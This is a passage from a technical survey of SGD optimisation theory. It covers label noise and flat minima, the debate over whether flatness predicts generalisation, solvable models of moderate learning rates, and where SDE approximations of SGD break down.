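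Label noise strengthens the effect because it adds a constant to the loss inside the integral, but too much can prevent convergence. With constant label noise, the second stage also applies. The trace of the Hessian here is proportional to a weighted sum of aⱼ² + cⱼ². For a given βⱼ = aⱼ² − cⱼ², the smallest value of aⱼ² + cⱼ² is |βⱼ|, so lowering the trace leads to a small weighted ℓ₁ norm.

Li, Wang and Arora use this to prove an advantage on new data. If only κ of d coefficients are nonzero, SGD with label noise recovers them from about κ ln d examples, from almost any starting point. Gradient descent in the kernel regime needs a number of examples proportional to d. With n examples, its expected error is at least (1 − n/d) times the error from always predicting zero, which is 60% of that error for 40 examples and 100 coefficients. The theorem guarantees that some small enough η works,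 but doesn't specify a value.

### Do flatter solutions generalise better?

Outside such special models, a lower trace matters for new data only if flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that they do. One argument is that the loss on new data looks like the training loss slightly shifted, and a shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum. Another is that flat minima tolerate rounding of the parameters, so the model can be described more briefly, which suggests less overfitting.

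Experiments also connected sharpness with test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues linked the poor test accuracy of networks trained with large batches to sharp minima, and in 2020 Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and test performance across many networks trained on small images. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), introduced in 2021, searches for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, and it often improves accuracy.

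Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised the best-known objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). In a network with rectified linear units, which output max(0, z), one can multiply the weights of one layer by a positive number and divide those of the next layer by it without changing the function the network computes. A suitable factor makes the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian arbitrarily large. A flat minimum can therefore be turned into a sharp one that generalises exactly as well.

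The two-parameter model has the same problem. If it predicts uvx for an input x, then (u, v) = (4, 1/4) and (1, 1) give identical predictions for every x, although the trace is 16.06 at the first point and 2 at the second. Over thousands of steps, label noise makes the solution flatter without improving its predictions on new data.

Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness needs a more careful definition, but they don't dispute that the flat minima found in practice had often generalised better. One reply is to measure curvature in a way that rescaling doesn't affect. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is calculated by changing each parameter in proportion to its size. In the two-parameter model, the corresponding trace is u²v² + v²u², which equals 2 at every solution. This answers the objection about rescaling, but it doesn't show that the new measure predicts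 test performance.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether flatter solutions generalise better. For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. For 50 language models that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. Among networks fine-tuned from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unfamiliar kinds of images.

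They then returned to CIFAR-10, the source of the earlier evidence, and trained 200 ResNet-18s, keeping only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones tended to have lower test errors. Across all the networks they kept, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the networks' outputs. Sharpness was more consistently correlated with the learning rate than with test error. This makes the earlier correlations harder to interpret. If higher learning rates make solutions flatter and also improve accuracy in some other way, flatness and accuracy will be correlated even if flatness has no effect on accuracy.

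Flatness can also fail to predict generalisation for reasons other than rescaling. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) study smooth convex losses and count a solution as flat only if the training loss is exactly zero throughout a ball around it. They construct problems in which a flat solution does badly on new data while a sharp one does as well as possible. An idealised version of SAM can converge to the bad flat solution. SAM itself can end at a sharp solution and also generalise badly, whereas gradient descent and SGD with suitable steps generalise optimally in the same setting. These worst-case constructions disprove the general claim that flat solutions always generalise well, but they don't show what happens in typical networks.

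Research since 2025 has not settled the matter. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, find that a tighter boundary between two classes can raise sharpness even when the network generalises perfectly. They argue that sharpness partly reflects how complicated the learned function has to be. By contrast, *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another sharpness measure, which is unaffected by rescaling, and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes the experimental evidence as mixed, and notes that in some models all flat minima have small weights, which bounds their test error. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise treats the bias of label noise towards flatter or simpler solutions as dependent on the model.

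Whether a flatter solution is better depends on the data as well as the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that in diagonal networks one version of adaptive sharpness equals the ℓ₁ norm of β, which suits sparse problems, and another equals the largest coefficient, which suits dense ones. For the data point (1, 2) with label 1 from the first section, the trace at a balanced solution of a diagonal network is proportional to |β₁| + 4|β₂|, so the flattest perfect fit is (1, 0). The minimum-norm solution, (0.2, 0.4), has a trace 1.8 times as large. Label noise therefore leads training to the true coefficients if they are (1, 0), but away from them if they are (0.2, 0.4).

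## Solvable models with moderate learning rates (2019–2023)

The theory so far mostly assumes a small learning rate but keeps the model general. From 2019, several groups instead studied models simple enough to analyse at larger rates. A larger rate changes the solution in some of these models and only the path to it in others. In a large class of regression problems, SGD trains faster than full-batch methods but does no better on new data.

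### A high initial rate changes what a network learns first

Practitioners often start with a high learning rate and lower it once the loss stops improving. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The run that started at 0.01 had better training and validation accuracy until the rate first dropped at epoch 60, after which the run that started at 0.1 overtook it. They attribute this to the order in which a network learns different patterns, and constructed a dataset on which they could prove this explanation.

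Each input has a P part, a Q part, or both. The P part is a noisy d-dimensional vector. A linear classifier can predict the label from it, but finding the right direction in d dimensions takes many examples. The Q part is a multiple of one of three vectors, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, where ζ is short and orthogonal to z. The label is +1 for z and −1 for the other two. No linear classifier can separate the two classes, but a neural network can memorise the three vectors from few examples.

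Suppose that 20% of the examples contain only P, 20% only Q, and 60% both. At a low rate, the network quickly memorises Q and then classifies the 60% correctly from Q alone. Under logistic loss, examples that the network already classifies confidently have almost no gradient, so it learns almost nothing about P from them and has to learn P from the 20% that contain only P. At a high rate, the network can't learn Q at first, so it learns P from the 80% of examples that contain it. After the rate drops, it also learns Q, which takes only 20% of the data.

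At the high learning rate, noise prevents the network from learning Q. To separate the three vectors z − ζ, z and z + ζ, the network's output must bend between them, which requires rectified linear units that switch on in the narrow gaps. Noise in the weights keeps moving the switching points, so the output stays nearly linear across the three vectors. A linear function's value at z is the average of its values at z − ζ and z + ζ, so it can't be positive at z and negative at the other two.

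In the formal result, the number of training examples n is much larger than the dimension d, but only about d/2 examples contain P alone, which is too few to learn a direction in d dimensions. If these examples make up a fraction p of the training set, the test error after training at a low rate is at least of order p, whereas with a high initial rate it is at most of order p√(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For d/n = 0.01, the second bound is ten times smaller, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor.

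The proof treats training as ordinary descent on convex functions and requires even this "large" rate to be small, so the rate isn't moderate in the sense of η times curvature being of order 1. The algorithm is full-batch gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise, not minibatch SGD. The rate matters because it sets the noise level in the weights. If the noise added to each gradient entry has variance τ² and the weight decay has strength ρ, the variance of each weight's noise settles at about ητ²/(2ρ), as in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck formula. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues prove the same guarantee for a low rate with extra noise inside the network, which they reduce later in training. On CIFAR-10, noise of this kind raised the validation accuracy of a low-rate run by 4.72%.

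They also tested the learning order directly by adding a small, easily memorised patch of 7 × 7 pixels to CIFAR-10 images. About 20% of the inputs were images without a patch, 16% were a patch alone, and 64% were images with a patch. The low-rate network learned the patch almost at once. The high-rate network did not learn it until the rate dropped, and neither did a low-rate network with added noise. The low-rate network reached 70% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 83% for low-rate training on the original dataset. The learning rate can therefore reverse the learning order in a real network, at least when the data contain an artificially added pattern.

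### Two directions of approach to one solution

The learning order changes the final network in this construction because the loss isn't convex and has many solutions. In linear regression, gradient descent and SGD both converge to the solution nearest the starting point. Wu and colleagues show that the order in which the two methods reduce the components of the error can still matter, because training usually stops before reaching that solution.

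Their simplest example has two data points, x₁ = (√κ, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), both with label 0. Under squared loss, the only solution is w = (0, 0). The average loss is ½(κw₁² + w₂²), with curvatures κ and 1, while the two single-example losses have curvatures 2κ and 2. Take κ = 4 and η = 1.1/κ = 0.275. An epoch of SGD consists of two steps, one on each example, and an epoch of gradient descent is a single step on the average. They multiply the two errors by these factors:

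- SGD multiplies w₁ by 1 − 2ηκ = −1.2 and w₂ by 1 − 2η = 0.45.
- Gradient descent multiplies w₁ by 1 − ηκ = −0.1 and w₂ by 1 − η = 0.725.

At this rate SGD is unstable in the high-curvature direction but quickly reduces the error in the other direction. Gradient descent is stable in both and almost eliminates w₁. After ten epochs, the rate drops to 0.1/κ = 0.025, and the factors become 0.8 and 0.95 for SGD, and 0.9 and 0.975 for gradient descent. The next table shows both algorithms starting from (0.6, 0.6).

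| Epochs | SGD: w₁ and w₂ | SGD: loss | Gradient descent: w₁ and w₂ | Gradient descent: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.7 and 0.0002 | 27.6 | 0.0000 and 0.0241 | 0.00029 |
| 30 | 0.0428 and 0.0001 | 0.0037 | 0.0000 and 0.0145 | 0.000105 |
| 38 | 0.0072 and 0.0000 | 0.000103 | 0.0000 and 0.0118 | 0.000070 |

When the learning rate drops, SGD has almost no error left in w₂ but a large error in w₁, so it approaches the solution along the high-curvature first axis, whereas gradient descent approaches along the low-curvature second axis.

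After 38 epochs, SGD has nearly the same training loss as gradient descent after 30, but it is half as far from the solution. Moving a given distance from the solution raises the training loss more in a steep direction, so at equal loss an error in that direction must be smaller. When both methods run for the same number of epochs, gradient descent is closer to the solution after 30 epochs but SGD is closer after 38, although SGD's training loss is still higher.

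In this example, the two feature vectors are orthogonal, so the order of the steps makes no difference and every run of SGD gives the same numbers at the end of each epoch. The bias comes from stepping on one steep loss at a time with a learning rate above that loss's stability threshold, rather than from randomness.

### Three theorems on direction

Wu and colleagues extend this to n examples whose feature vectors point in uniformly random directions in d dimensions and have length at most 1. The labels come from a linear model without noise. The dimension must exceed a high power of n, which makes the feature vectors nearly orthogonal. If a minibatch of size b contains the longest feature vector, whose squared length is λ₁, the minibatch loss has curvature of about 2λ₁/b along that vector, so the stability threshold is η = b/λ₁.

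The three theorems describe the error that remains within the span of the feature vectors. The limits on the learning rate hold up to corrections that vanish as d grows.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | Direction of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, moderate rate | Between b/λ₁ and b/λ₂ at first, then below b/(2λ₁) | Highest curvature |
| Gradient descent | Below n/(2λ₁) throughout | Lowest curvature |
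| SGD, small rate | Below b/(2λ₁) throughout | Lowest curvature |

The theorems also require a clear gap between λ₁ and λ₂ and a starting point that doesn't already fit any example. For the moderate rate, the first phase must be long enough to remove nearly all the error in the other directions. The number of epochs this takes grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The second phase must stop at a suitable time. In the two-point example, the low rate shrinks w₁ faster than w₂, so SGD eventually loses its bias. The two errors become equal, at roughly 0.00001, about 57 epochs after the learning rate drops. After that, SGD also approaches the minimum along the low-curvature direction.

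A fourth theorem deals with test loss, which in this model is proportional to the squared distance from the true parameters. At equal training loss, SGD with the moderate schedule comes close to the lowest test loss among the points it can reach. For gradient descent and for SGD at a small rate, the part of the test loss that training can remove is larger by a factor of about the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the data matrix. This factor doesn't shrink as training goes on, but the test losses do. If training continues to a perfect fit, both algorithms arrive at the same parameters, so the bias matters only with early stopping.

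Even then, it affects only a small part of the test loss. Neither algorithm can move the parameters outside the span of the n feature vectors, and on average a fraction 1 − n/d of the initial test loss lies there. Wu and colleagues confirmed the predicted directions in a regression experiment with 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions. At that size, 99% of the initial test loss lies outside the span, so neither algorithm can reduce it.

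In an experiment closer to practice, they trained a five-layer convolutional network on 2,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, later lowered to 0.001, approached its solution along directions of relatively high curvature and had the best test accuracy. SGD and gradient descent at 0.001 throughout had similar results to each other and lower test accuracy. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the direction caused the higher accuracy. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, object that explanations based on strongly convex models must be incomplete, because such models have only one solution, while networks can fit the training data perfectly in many ways that perform very differently on new data.

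### Large steps in diagonal linear networks

Diagonal linear networks have many perfect fits that training can reach. Pesme and colleagues had used an SDE to show that SGD behaves as if training had started from a smaller initialisation scale α, which leads to sparser solutions, but their proof covered only tiny learning rates. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) analysed the discrete algorithm instead.

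Each coefficient is βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, with uⱼ = √2 α and vⱼ = 0 at the start. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the current minibatch loss with respect to βⱼ. One step replaces uⱼ by uⱼ − ηgⱼvⱼ and vⱼ by vⱼ − ηgⱼuⱼ, so it multiplies uⱼ² − vⱼ² by exactly 1 − η²gⱼ². This is the same identity as in the two-parameter model of the previous section. Multiplying the factors over the whole run gives an effective starting scale for each coefficient:

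α∞,ⱼ² = α² × the product over all steps of |1 − η²gⱼ²|

If training converges to a perfect fit, that fit minimises, up to a small correction, the function that gradient flow would minimise from this scale:

φ(β) = ½ Σⱼ (βⱼ arcsinh(βⱼ/α∞,ⱼ²) − √(βⱼ² + α∞,ⱼ⁴) + α∞,ⱼ²)

The result holds for any learning rate and any batch size, including full batches. When ηgⱼ is small, each factor is close to exp(−η²gⱼ²), which gives the kind of formula Pesme and colleagues derived from the SDE. At ηgⱼ = 0.1 both expressions are 0.990, but at 0.9 the exact factor is 0.19 and the exponential is 0.44. Once ηgⱼ exceeds √2, the exact factor is greater than 1, so a step increases the effective scale instead of reducing it.

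A second theorem guarantees convergence if η is at most c/(LB), where c is a numerical constant and L bounds the curvature of the minibatch losses as functions of β. Up to logarithmic factors, B is the smallest possible value of max |βⱼ| among all β that fit the data perfectly. Near a solution with |uⱼ| = |vⱼ|, the curvature in the parameters uⱼ and vⱼ is about 2|βⱼ| times the curvature in βⱼ. The condition therefore keeps η times the minibatch curvature below some constant so, unlike the earlier result, it allows moderate learning rates.

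The formula for α∞ doesn't predict a run in advance, because the gradients depend on the path. But one can use it to work out why large steps affect SGD and gradient descent differently. For small scales, φ is roughly a weighted ℓ₁ norm:

φ(β) ≈ Σⱼ ln(1/α∞,ⱼ) |βⱼ|

If large steps reduce every α∞,ⱼ about equally, the weights stay nearly equal and training favours a small ordinary ℓ₁ norm, which suits sparse problems. If they reduce some scales much more than others, training avoids the coefficients whose scales shrink most.

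Suppose the perfect fits satisfy 3β₁ + 2β₂ = 3 and α = 0.1. With equal weights of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the solution (1, 0) has a penalty of 2.3 and (0, 1.5) has a penalty of 3.5, so training converges to roughly (1, 0). If large steps lower the first coefficient's scale to 0.01 and leave the second's unchanged, the penalty of (1, 0) rises to ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and training converges to roughly (0, 1.5). If the true coefficients are (1, 0), the larger learning rate therefore gives the wrong solution.

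The gradients at the start of training indicate which coefficients lose the most. Suppose 20 examples have independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and three of the true coefficients are 1 and the others are 0. The mean squared gradients at β = 0 are as follows.

| | True coefficient 1 | True coefficient 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.2 | 0.15 | 8 |
| SGD with single examples | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |

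The gradient averaged over the dataset points mostly at the true coefficients, so gradient descent with large steps penalises the coefficients it should keep. A single example's gradient is large in every coordinate, so SGD reduces all the scales by similar amounts. Even and colleagues observed in simulations that the first few steps largely determine this pattern, but they didn't prove it.

The experiments used sparse regression problems with 20 examples, 30 features and three nonzero coefficients. At small learning rates, SGD and gradient descent both matched gradient flow. As the rate increased, the test loss fell for SGD and rose for gradient descent. The effects were strongest just below the rate at which training diverged. At such a rate η, gradient descent first moves towards the sparse solution, but it can't settle there because the curvature is above 2/η. The parameters of the three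 nonzero coefficients oscillate, while those of the others stay near zero, where their gradients almost vanish. The oscillation further lowers the scales of the three coefficients and pushes the coefficients themselves towards zero.

This result counts against any general claim that larger steps regularise helpfully. In this model, the SDE's prediction for SGD still broadly holds at learning rates where the SDE proof doesn't apply. A large learning rate also changes the solution that gradient descent finds, but makes it worse.

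### Loss plateaus and sparse features

Andriushchenko and colleagues investigated whether SGD at large rates has a similar bias in ordinary networks. The training loss of a network trained at a high constant rate often falls at first and then levels off well above zero. Training longer at that rate doesn't lower the loss, but it can improve test accuracy after the rate drops. The regression model of Wu and colleagues partly explains this, since the flat directions keep improving while a steep one is unstable. But nothing limits the instability on a quadratic, and in the two-point example the loss rose from 0.9 to 27.6 within ten epochs.

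Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a non-quadratic loss can level off, using a one-parameter model that predicts xθ² when the correct output is x and has the loss ¼(x − xθ²)². If every input lies between a and b, θ starts between 0 and 1, and the learning rate η is between 1/a² and 1.25/b², the loss never falls to zero and never diverges. Eventually, θ jumps from one side of the solution to the other at every step. For example, with all inputs equal to 1 and η = 1.1, θ eventually alternates between 0.815 and 1.116, and the loss between 0.028 and 0.015. Both conditions on η can hold only if the inputs differ by less than about 12%, so the result illustrates plateaus but is not a general theory of them.

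A loss plateau matters because it sustains the noise in SGD. Under squared loss, an SGD step is equivalent to a full-batch step with random noise added to the labels, and the variance of that noise is proportional to the training loss. The loss stays roughly constant on a plateau, so ordinary SGD acts much like gradient descent with label noise of constant size. Andriushchenko and colleagues model this stage with an SDE and conjecture that its noise reduces the network's sensitivity to parameters it doesn't need to fit the data. They base the conjecture on an analogy with diagonal networks and present it as open for other models.

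To test it, they trained networks with SGD and no explicit regularisation, and varied how long the high learning rate lasted. They measured feature sparsity as the average fraction of a layer's units that are active and distinct, treating units whose outputs have a correlation of at least 0.95 as one unit. A lower fraction means sparser features.

- In a diagonal network with 80 examples, 200 features and 20 nonzero coefficients, a longer plateau gave a sparser solution and a lower test loss.
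- On the 12-point problem of Blanc and colleagues, a two-layer network with 100 units learned a simple function made of a few straight pieces, without any label noise. This needed a rate that rose slowly before it dropped.
- Three-layer networks learned from 50 examples that a much smaller network had labelled. All the runs reached a training loss of about 0.001, but those with longer plateaus had lower test losses and sparser features.
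- In DenseNets, deep convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 50–60% of the units in a late layer were typically active and distinct after training at small rates, and 10–20% after training at larger ones. On CIFAR-100 without data augmentation, the test error was 60% at a small rate and 35% with a large one.

The third result is especially useful because equal training losses rule out the explanation that some runs had trained further. For the image classifiers, Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error or only accompany it. The learning rate affects both, so the correlation has the same weakness as the one between flatness and accuracy. On the 12-point problem, an even higher learning rate left the network unable to fit all the points.

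In diagonal networks, full-batch gradient descent with a high learning rate generally missed the sparsest solution, as Even and colleagues also found. The sparse solutions came from combining a high learning rate with minibatch noise.

### Exact formulas for high-dimensional regression

For large regression problems it is possible to calculate the training and test losses of SGD almost exactly, without assuming small steps. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, consider SGD with single examples that it draws repeatedly from a fixed dataset. The number of examples and the number of features are both large, and the data must be random enough that no few examples or directions dominate. Over any fixed number of epochs, the losses of SGD then stay close to those of the equation

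dX = −∇L(X) dt + (2ηL(X)H)^(1/2) dW

Here L is half the mean squared error and H is its Hessian. This is an SDE like those in the earlier sections, with 2L(X)H in place of the gradient noise covariance. The noise has the same form as label noise, except that the mean squared error, 2L, replaces the fixed noise variance.

The equation works at moderate learning rates because a rate that is large relative to the curvature of each single-example loss can still be small relative to the sharpness of the average loss. With feature vectors of length 1, each single-example loss has curvature 1, and SGD is stable for η up to 2. The sharpness of the average loss, however, tends to zero as the dimension grows. A single step can therefore greatly change the error on one example while barely changing the average loss, and many such steps add up to a smooth path.

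The randomness also averages out, so the losses follow deterministic formulas. Let Ψ(t) be the training loss and Ω(t) the test loss, and let T be the Hessian of the test loss, which is also quadratic. Without an explicit regulariser,

Ψ(t) = (training loss of gradient flow at t) + ∫₀ᵗ η tr(H² e^(−2H(t−s))) Ψ(s) ds

Ω(t) = (test loss of gradient flow at t) + ∫₀ᵗ η tr(TH e^(−2H(t−s))) Ψ(s) ds

The integrals add up the noise from all earlier times s. The noise is stronger when the training loss Ψ(s) is higher, and its effect fades as training continues. If the test loss is convex, neither integral can be negative. At equal training time, SGD therefore never has a lower test loss than gradient flow, and Paquette and colleagues conclude that its noise provides no implicit regularisation in this setting. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. On a quadratic loss, the average of the SDE's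 solutions follows gradient flow, and the average of a convex loss over a set of points is at least the loss at their mean.

The harm is often small. At η = 1, SGD's final training loss is twice that of gradient flow. But if gradient flow reaches zero training loss, SGD does too, and the extra test loss also vanishes. Lowering the learning rate towards zero also removes the harm.

SGD does gain speed, an effect Paquette and colleagues call implicit conditioning. Gradient descent needs a learning rate low enough for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which makes it slow along the smallest. With well-tuned momentum, the number of epochs it needs grows as the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For SGD, the number grows in proportion to the ratio of an average eigenvalue (the trace divided by the number of examples) to the smallest. If the smallest, average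 and largest eigenvalues are 1, 100 and 1,000,000, the two measures are 1,000 and 100, so SGD needs about a tenth as many epochs. If the largest is only 400, they are 20 and 100, so gradient descent with momentum needs about a fifth as many epochs as SGD. The image datasets Paquette and colleagues examined tended to favour SGD.

When SGD and gradient descent are compared on a limited budget, SGD may therefore have the lower test loss only because it has trained further. This result doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, who compared the algorithms at equal training loss and let SGD exceed the stability threshold for a single example.

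Later work suggests that the agreement with an SDE at moderate rates is special to regression. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, derived the limit for a class of nonlinear models. In this limit, SGD uses each example at separate random moments, so the example's effect arrives in jumps. The standard SDE replaces these jumps with Brownian motion of the same mean and variance. This doesn't affect quadratic quantities in linear regression, such as the losses, because they depend only on that mean and variance. The difference does matter in nonlinear models, where simulated SGD could reach local minima that generalised differently from those of the SDE or gradient flow. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, analysed the SDE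 for nonlinear models and recovered the formulas of Paquette and colleagues as the special case of linear regression.

### What makes these models solvable

Each of the four main analyses depends on a simplification that deep networks lack.

| Model | What makes it solvable | What differs in deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, two patterns | Separate weights handle each pattern in the basic version, and the noise doesn't depend on the data | Patterns share weights, and minibatch noise depends on the current errors |
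| Wu and colleagues, nearly orthogonal data | The error on each example changes almost independently, and the curvature is constant | Learning one example changes the predictions on others, and the curvature changes |
| Even and colleagues, diagonal network | Each coefficient has its own two parameters and an exact rule for uⱼ² − vⱼ² | Layers mix their inputs, and no similar rule determines the solution |
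| Paquette and colleagues, large regression | The Hessian is fixed, and only the mean and covariance of the noise affect the losses | The Hessian changes, and other features of the noise can affect the outcome |

Constant curvature is probably the most important of these simplifications at moderate learning rates. On a quadratic, a direction whose curvature exceeds the stability threshold stays unstable unless the learning rate falls. In the diagonal network, oscillations at a large learning rate move the parameters to a region of lower curvature, where training can converge without a change in learning rate. Deep networks behave similarly, but they lack the exact rule that lets us calculate where the oscillations lead in the diagonal network.

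## Why the approximation fails when learning rate times curvature is not small (2020–2026)

In the large regression problems of Paquette and colleagues, an SDE describes SGD well at moderate learning rates, but on a single quadratic with ηλ = 1.5, gradient flow gives the wrong sign at every odd step. Adding noise to that quadratic helps explain the difference, because SGD and its SDE can both be solved exactly in that case. Comparing the two solutions shows how large the error is, which term causes it, and how much of it a better equation could remove.

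### The small quantity is ηλ

Without noise, the error on a quadratic depends on η and λ only through their product, as the first section showed. The same holds with noise. Let the loss be L = ½λw² and the minibatch gradient λw + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and constant variance σ². Writing w = (σ/λ)z and ξ = σε turns a step of SGD into

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηλ(zₖ + εₖ)

An expansion in powers of the learning rate η is in effect an expansion in powers of ηλ, where λ is the curvature. This is hard to see in the theorems about the SDE because they fix the loss before η tends to zero, so the curvature becomes part of the constant in the error bound. Yaida (2018) states explicitly in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* that the SDE is justified only if η times the Hessian is much less than 1 and the noise is Gaussian.

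### The exact variance on a quadratic

One step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ and adds independent noise with variance η²σ². The variance v of w therefore follows

vₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)²vₖ + η²σ²

It settles if ηλ is below 2. Setting vₖ₊₁ = vₖ gives

v = ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ))

The SDE gives a stationary variance of ησ²/(2λ), as the section on SDEs showed. The exact value is larger by a factor of 2/(2 − ηλ), which is about 1.05 at ηλ = 0.1, 2 at ηλ = 1 and 20 at ηλ = 1.9. When ηλ = 1, each step cancels the current position, so the new position is −ηξ and its variance is η²σ², twice the SDE's value.

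As ηλ approaches 2, the true variance grows without limit, but the standard SDE's variance stays finite at every learning rate. The SDE has no stability threshold at λ = 2/η because a continuous path that moves towards the minimum can't jump over it. Under the SDE, the average loss is also ησ²/4 above the minimum in every valley, whereas the exact excess is ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ)), which is higher in sharper valleys.

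Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the problem for many parameters. If S is the covariance of the parameters, it satisfies

HS + SH − ηHSH = ηΣ

The continuous-time equation lacks the term ηHSH. The noise must have a finite covariance in the stationary state but doesn't have to be Gaussian. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives an equation of the same kind for SGD linearised around a minimum, provided η is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of H.

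The missing term changes the shape of the distribution as well as its size. With curvatures of 1 and 0.1, a noise variance of 1 in both directions, and η = 1.5, the SDE gives variances of 0.75 and 7.5, while the exact values are 3 and 8.1. The SDE therefore underestimates the variance by a factor of four in the sharp direction but by only about 8% in the flat one.

Liu and colleagues simulated the one-parameter case with 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each and found that the exact formula held at every learning rate up to the threshold. They also tried linear regression with 1,000 examples and batches of 100, assuming that the noise covariance was proportional to the Hessian. Their formula slightly overestimated the variance but was much closer than the SDE. Momentum with coefficient μ raises the limit on ηλ from 2 to 2(1 + μ), so ηλ = 2.75 is stable only when μ is above 0.375. The variance diverged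 as they lowered μ towards that value, while the continuous-time theory predicted no divergence.

These errors also affect arguments about how SGD leaves sharp minima. A common continuous-time calculation assumes that the noise is proportional to the Hessian. If we multiply the loss by a constant, the barrier and the curvature grow by the same factor, and the calculation predicts no change in the ratio of the escape rate to the curvature at the top of the barrier. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, this ratio rose. Their discrete-time formula predicted the rise, but they had to multiply the formula by an empirical constant to match the measured rates.

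### Curvature that varies between minibatches

So far every minibatch loss has had the same curvature. Now let the minibatch gradient be aw + ξ, where the curvature a is independent of ξ and varies between minibatches with mean λ and variance Γ. (Γ no longer denotes the gradient spread from the section on modified losses.) *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to compare SGD with its SDE.

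A step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. The average of (1 − ηa)² is (1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ, so for a distribution centred at zero

vₖ₊₁ = ((1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ)vₖ + η²σ²

The variance stays finite if the factor in front of vₖ is below 1, which means

ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ)

In the SDE, the noise variance at X is σ² + ΓX², so dv/dt = −2λv + η(σ² + Γv). The variance then stays finite if

ηΓ < 2λ

When λ = η = 1 and Γ = 1.5, the SDE's condition holds because Γ is below 2, and its variance settles at 2σ². SGD's condition fails because it requires Γ to be below 1. Each SGD step multiplies the variance by 1.5 and adds σ², so a variance that starts at zero reaches about 113σ² after ten steps and keeps growing.

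The two conditions differ only by the term ηλ². If ηλ is small, they nearly coincide, even when fluctuations are strong enough to bring SGD close to instability. This is the case in the regression problems of Paquette and colleagues, so the missing term is negligible there.

Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, calculated the noise exactly for linear regression with Gaussian features. With one parameter, label noise of variance σ² and batches of b examples, their result reduces to

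v = ησ²/(b(2 − ηλ − 2ηλ/b))

This formula shows why the linear scaling rule eventually fails. If ηλ = 0.1 and b = 8, multiplying both by 16 gives ηλ = 1.6 and b = 128. The ratio η/b stays the same, and so does the SDE's variance. But the bracketed expression after b falls from 1.875 to 0.375, so the true variance rises fivefold.

With many parameters, SGD can become unstable even though ηλ is small in every direction, because noise from each direction feeds into the others. For D directions of equal curvature, the stability condition that Ziyin and colleagues derive for high-dimensional regression is

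D/(2/(ηλ) − 1 + 1/b) < b

With 1,000 directions and batches of ten, ηλ must stay below about 0.02, a hundredth of the limit for gradient descent. A similar effect appeared in two-layer networks on MNIST at η = 0.5, where the training loss began to fluctuate violently once the width reached about 200. Dividing the learning rate by the width kept the fluctuations roughly constant.

They also argue that a large learning rate regularises regression so strongly that the best weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, can be negative. Their theorem supports a narrower conclusion. In its model, the labels contain no noise, and training without weight decay reaches zero test loss whenever it is stable. Negative weight decay is better only when training would otherwise diverge, because it lowers the curvature. A logistic regression on MNIST with η = 1.5 also did best with negative weight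 decay, but the theorem doesn't establish why.

### Infinite variance without divergence

The variance can grow even when individual runs don't diverge. Suppose the curvature in the example with Γ = 1.5 is Gaussian. The factor 1 − ηa then has mean zero and variance 1.5, but the average of ln|1 − ηa| is about −0.43, so over a long run the typical factor per step is e^(−0.43) ≈ 0.65. The effect of the starting point therefore fades, and a typical run settles into a stationary distribution, with occasional excursions so large that the variance is infinite. Runs diverge only if η²Γ exceeds about 3.6.

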